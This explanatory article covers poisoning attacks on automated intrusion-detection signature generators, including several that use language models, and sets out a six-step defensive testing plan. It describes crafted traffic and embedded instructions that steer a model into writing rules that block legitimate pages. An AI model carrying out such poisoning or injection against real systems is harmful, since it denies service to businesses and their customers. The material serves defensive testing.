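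In one laboratory demonstration, a remote user could get a log of failed logins deleted because the log recorded text the user had typed. Something similar had already happened outside the lab by 2014, when the signature of an old virus turned up in the public record of Bitcoin transactions and Microsoft's software removed the file from users' machines. Wressnegger and colleagues say it's unclear who put the signature there or why.

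These cases show that the allergy attack works against automated products in use, but they all concern files, so they aren't evidence of an attack on a deployed generator of network signatures.

### Rules written by language models

The new generators use different inputs. Hex2Sign uses a language model to write rules for the intrusion detection system Suricata from honeypot traffic, which anyone can send. *GenTI* (2026) describes it as a successor to systems such as Honeycomb. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) uses malicious software packages, whose contents an attacker controls completely. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) uses written threat reports. Its tests include whether a rule is valid and how closely the rules resemble the report's text, but a rule can do well on both and still match normal activity.

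Three systems that learn from traffic are closer to Autograph and Polygraph. *RuleAutoPilot* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) starts from everything a malicious program sends and receives while it runs in a test environment. The system in *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (Yamamoto and Katsurai, 2026) needs only one web request that carries out an attack. *GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also handles one attack sample at a time, and can either write a new rule or change an existing one.

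| System | Checks on a new rule | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| RuleAutoPilot | It loads in Suricata, matches the malicious program's traffic and stays silent on traffic from harmless programs | 0.006% of harmless recordings |
| Yamamoto and Katsurai's system | The attack works on a simulated server, and normal values don't look like attacks | 0 of 281 messages |
| GRIDAI | It loads and matches the new sample; a changed rule must also match an older sample | 0.5% in Yamamoto and Katsurai's tests |

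RuleAutoPilot's third check reduces false alerts. Without it, 0.128 percent of harmless recordings triggered an alert. But these recordings come from ordinary Windows programs, so they don't represent what a company's customers or staff do online.

A malicious program's author chooses which addresses the program contacts. In a test on 40 recordings of encrypted traffic, RuleAutoPilot wrote 89 rules. Of these, 38 matched a domain name the program looked up, and 26 matched the server name it sent when opening an encrypted connection. The author could make the program contact a small shop's website as well as the attacker's server. If the language model writes a rule for the shop's name, the rule loads and matches the program's traffic. It also passes the third check unless one of the harmless programs contacted the same shop.

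The model might recognise the shop as harmless, but it makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In a comparison on 200 recordings, an average of about a third of the alerts from its rules were for flows that expert-written rules didn't flag, counting only recordings for which it wrote rules. Rehman and colleagues point out that some of those alerts may be valid. They also exclude attackers who adapt their traffic to the system, so their results don't show how well it would resist the shop attack.

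The 0.006 percent figure must be an average over the many sets of rules that RuleAutoPilot wrote, because one harmless recording out of 981 is already 0.1 percent. If it is the average for each of the 1,296 malicious recordings, installing all the rules together could trigger alerts on up to 1,296 × 0.006 percent, or nearly 8 percent, of harmless recordings. The share would be lower if several rules matched the same recordings.

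Yamamoto and Katsurai give the language model the narrower task of identifying the part of the request that carries the attack. An ordinary program then writes a rule that applies only to the requested page and that part of the request, which limits accidental damage. However, the language model also writes the simulated server used for testing, so a successful test shows that the request works against the model's simulation of the vulnerability, whereas Vigilante replayed an attack against the real program.

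Yamamoto and Katsurai do not report a poisoning test. They assume that a honeypot or monitoring system has already supplied an attack, and they leave mixtures of attack and normal traffic to future work.

GRIDAI's checks are better at preserving detection than at keeping rules from blocking normal traffic. Suppose an existing rule matches "GETxyzzy", and an attacker gets the language model to classify "GETorders" as a variant of the same attack. The changed rule must match both samples. It could look for "GET", or for either "xyzzy" or "orders", but either rule would block the order page. Keeping the older sample ensures that the changed rule still detects the first attack, but it can't reveal that the rule also blocks normal traffic.

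### Tracing the inputs and counting the sources

An organisation that wants to let a generator block traffic can first test it in six steps, based on the known attacks. The first step is to list every input, including the normal traffic, the labels and any outside service the generator consults, and find out who can write each one.

Tracing a rule generator's inputs reveals data that the organisation treats as its own observations even though outsiders can change it. For RuleAutoPilot, this would include the results from VirusTotal, which the researchers used to confirm that their harmless programs were harmless. The attacker in 2013 influenced VirusTotal's results by uploading files. If enough products wrongly flagged a legitimate program, the operator might drop it from the harmless collection, and a rule that blocked its traffic could then pass the third check.

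The second step is to count how many independent sources must agree before the generator produces a rule. GRIDAI needs one sample. Autograph needs two senders and EarlyBird needs 30, but a single attacker can control all of those senders.

Verdicts need the same scrutiny as addresses. If 14 companies flag a file because Kaspersky did, there is only one source, and a single attacker could manufacture the agreement. Under Batchelder and Jia's remedies, Microsoft's automation stopped giving credit for certain detections, and the rules for sharing samples between companies began to require a statement of where each sample came from.

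### Attacking the generator before anyone else does

In the third step, the organisation's testers poison an isolated copy of the generator. In a targeted test, they try to get a rule that matches something that must never be blocked, such as the order page. In an untargeted test, they try to get any rule that blocks a lot of legitimate traffic. They should record how many crafted samples each attack takes, and repeat both tests with an attacker who knows how the generator works.

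The test should add crafted samples to the training data rather than random normal traffic, because Polygraph tolerated far more random noise than noise designed to resemble the worm. If the generator uses a language model, the crafted samples should also include instructions to write a particular rule, since language models sometimes follow instructions in the data they process.

Testers also need to check whether poisoning makes the rules miss attacks, using copies of the attack that the generator hasn't seen. This test reveals rules that depend on bytes the attack doesn't need. Yamamoto and Katsurai's detection rate of 81.5 percent comes from the same requests that their system used to write the rules. Rehman and colleagues tried rules from one recording on other recordings of the same family of malicious programs. RuleAutoPilot's rules matched something in 58 percent of cases, compared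 with 55 percent for expert-written rules. That is a good result for ordinary variation, but it doesn't show how well the rules would work if an attacker added red herrings.

### Measuring false positives on later traffic

The fourth step measures each rule on normal traffic recorded after the training data. Suppose a site receives ten million legitimate requests a day and a rule matches 0.008 percent of them, the rate Newsome and colleagues measured for Polygraph's Bayes signature for the Apache worm:

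10,000,000 × 0.00008 = 800 blocked requests a day.

Even this number is uncertain, because the rate comes from ten matches. If the matches were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 400 to 1,500 blocked requests a day.

A test with no matches at all doesn't mean that a rule is harmless either. A common rule of thumb is that if none of n randomly chosen requests match, the true rate is probably no higher than 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For the same site:

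| Requests tested, with no matches | Highest likely rate | Requests blocked per day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 281 | 1.1% | about 107,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The first row uses the same number of messages as Yamamoto and Katsurai's test, 281. Their rules' false positive rate is probably much lower than 1.1 percent, because each rule applies to one part of one page, but a test of 281 messages is too small to confirm that.

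An overall rate also doesn't show who is affected. The 800 blocked requests might be scattered across the site, where most customers would never notice, or they might be every request for a page that gets 800 visits a day. The organisation should measure false positives separately for each important page or service. It should also measure them for all active rules together, since 100 rules that each block a different 800 requests would block 80,000. Later traffic reveals harmful rules that looked safe because the original sample was too small, too old or too narrow.

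### Report-only mode, expiry and rollback

The fifth step is to run a new rule for a while in report-only mode, in which the IDS raises an alarm but lets the request through. This tests the rule on pages, products and dates newer than the recorded test traffic, so this step can catch a signature that matches a future date, such as "/03/14/".

An analyst has to check the alarms. If each takes three minutes, 800 would take 40 hours, so the analyst would have to check a random sample each day. The sample should include some alarms from every important page, or a small page that is completely blocked could be missed.

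Report-only mode also lets real attacks through. Even ten minutes would have been too long against Slammer, but other attacks allow more time. Rehman and colleagues describe a flaw in widely used web software that researchers disclosed on 3 December 2025. No attacks were known at that point, but within five days signs of intruders had appeared on vulnerable machines. A few hours of report-only operation right after the disclosure would probably have done little harm. A fixed trial period reveals only the bad rules that take effect during it, so an attacker who knows its length can choose a date just after it ends for a bad rule to take effect.

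The last step is to give every rule an expiry date and test how quickly the organisation can withdraw it. A bad rule that blocks 800 requests a day will block 24,000 in 30 days if nobody notices it. When a rule expires, the generator should renew it only if it passes the false positive test on recent traffic, recorded before the filter removes anything. A rule that still stops confirmed attacks may be worth renewing despite a few false positives, but a person should make that decision.

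To test rollback, the organisation can install a deliberately bad rule on a test network and time its removal. Microsoft took up to eight hours to remove a bad rule. If traffic is spread evenly, the 0.008 percent rule would block about 270 requests in that time, while a rule matching 10 percent of requests would block more than 300,000.

Deleting the rule may not be enough, because the generator can produce it again on its next run if the poisoned samples stay in the suspicious pool. Copies may also survive elsewhere, as they did in 2013, when one of Microsoft's partners copied a bad signature and got a false positive of its own. A rollback test should continue until the generator has run again without recreating the rule and everyone who received a copy has removed it.
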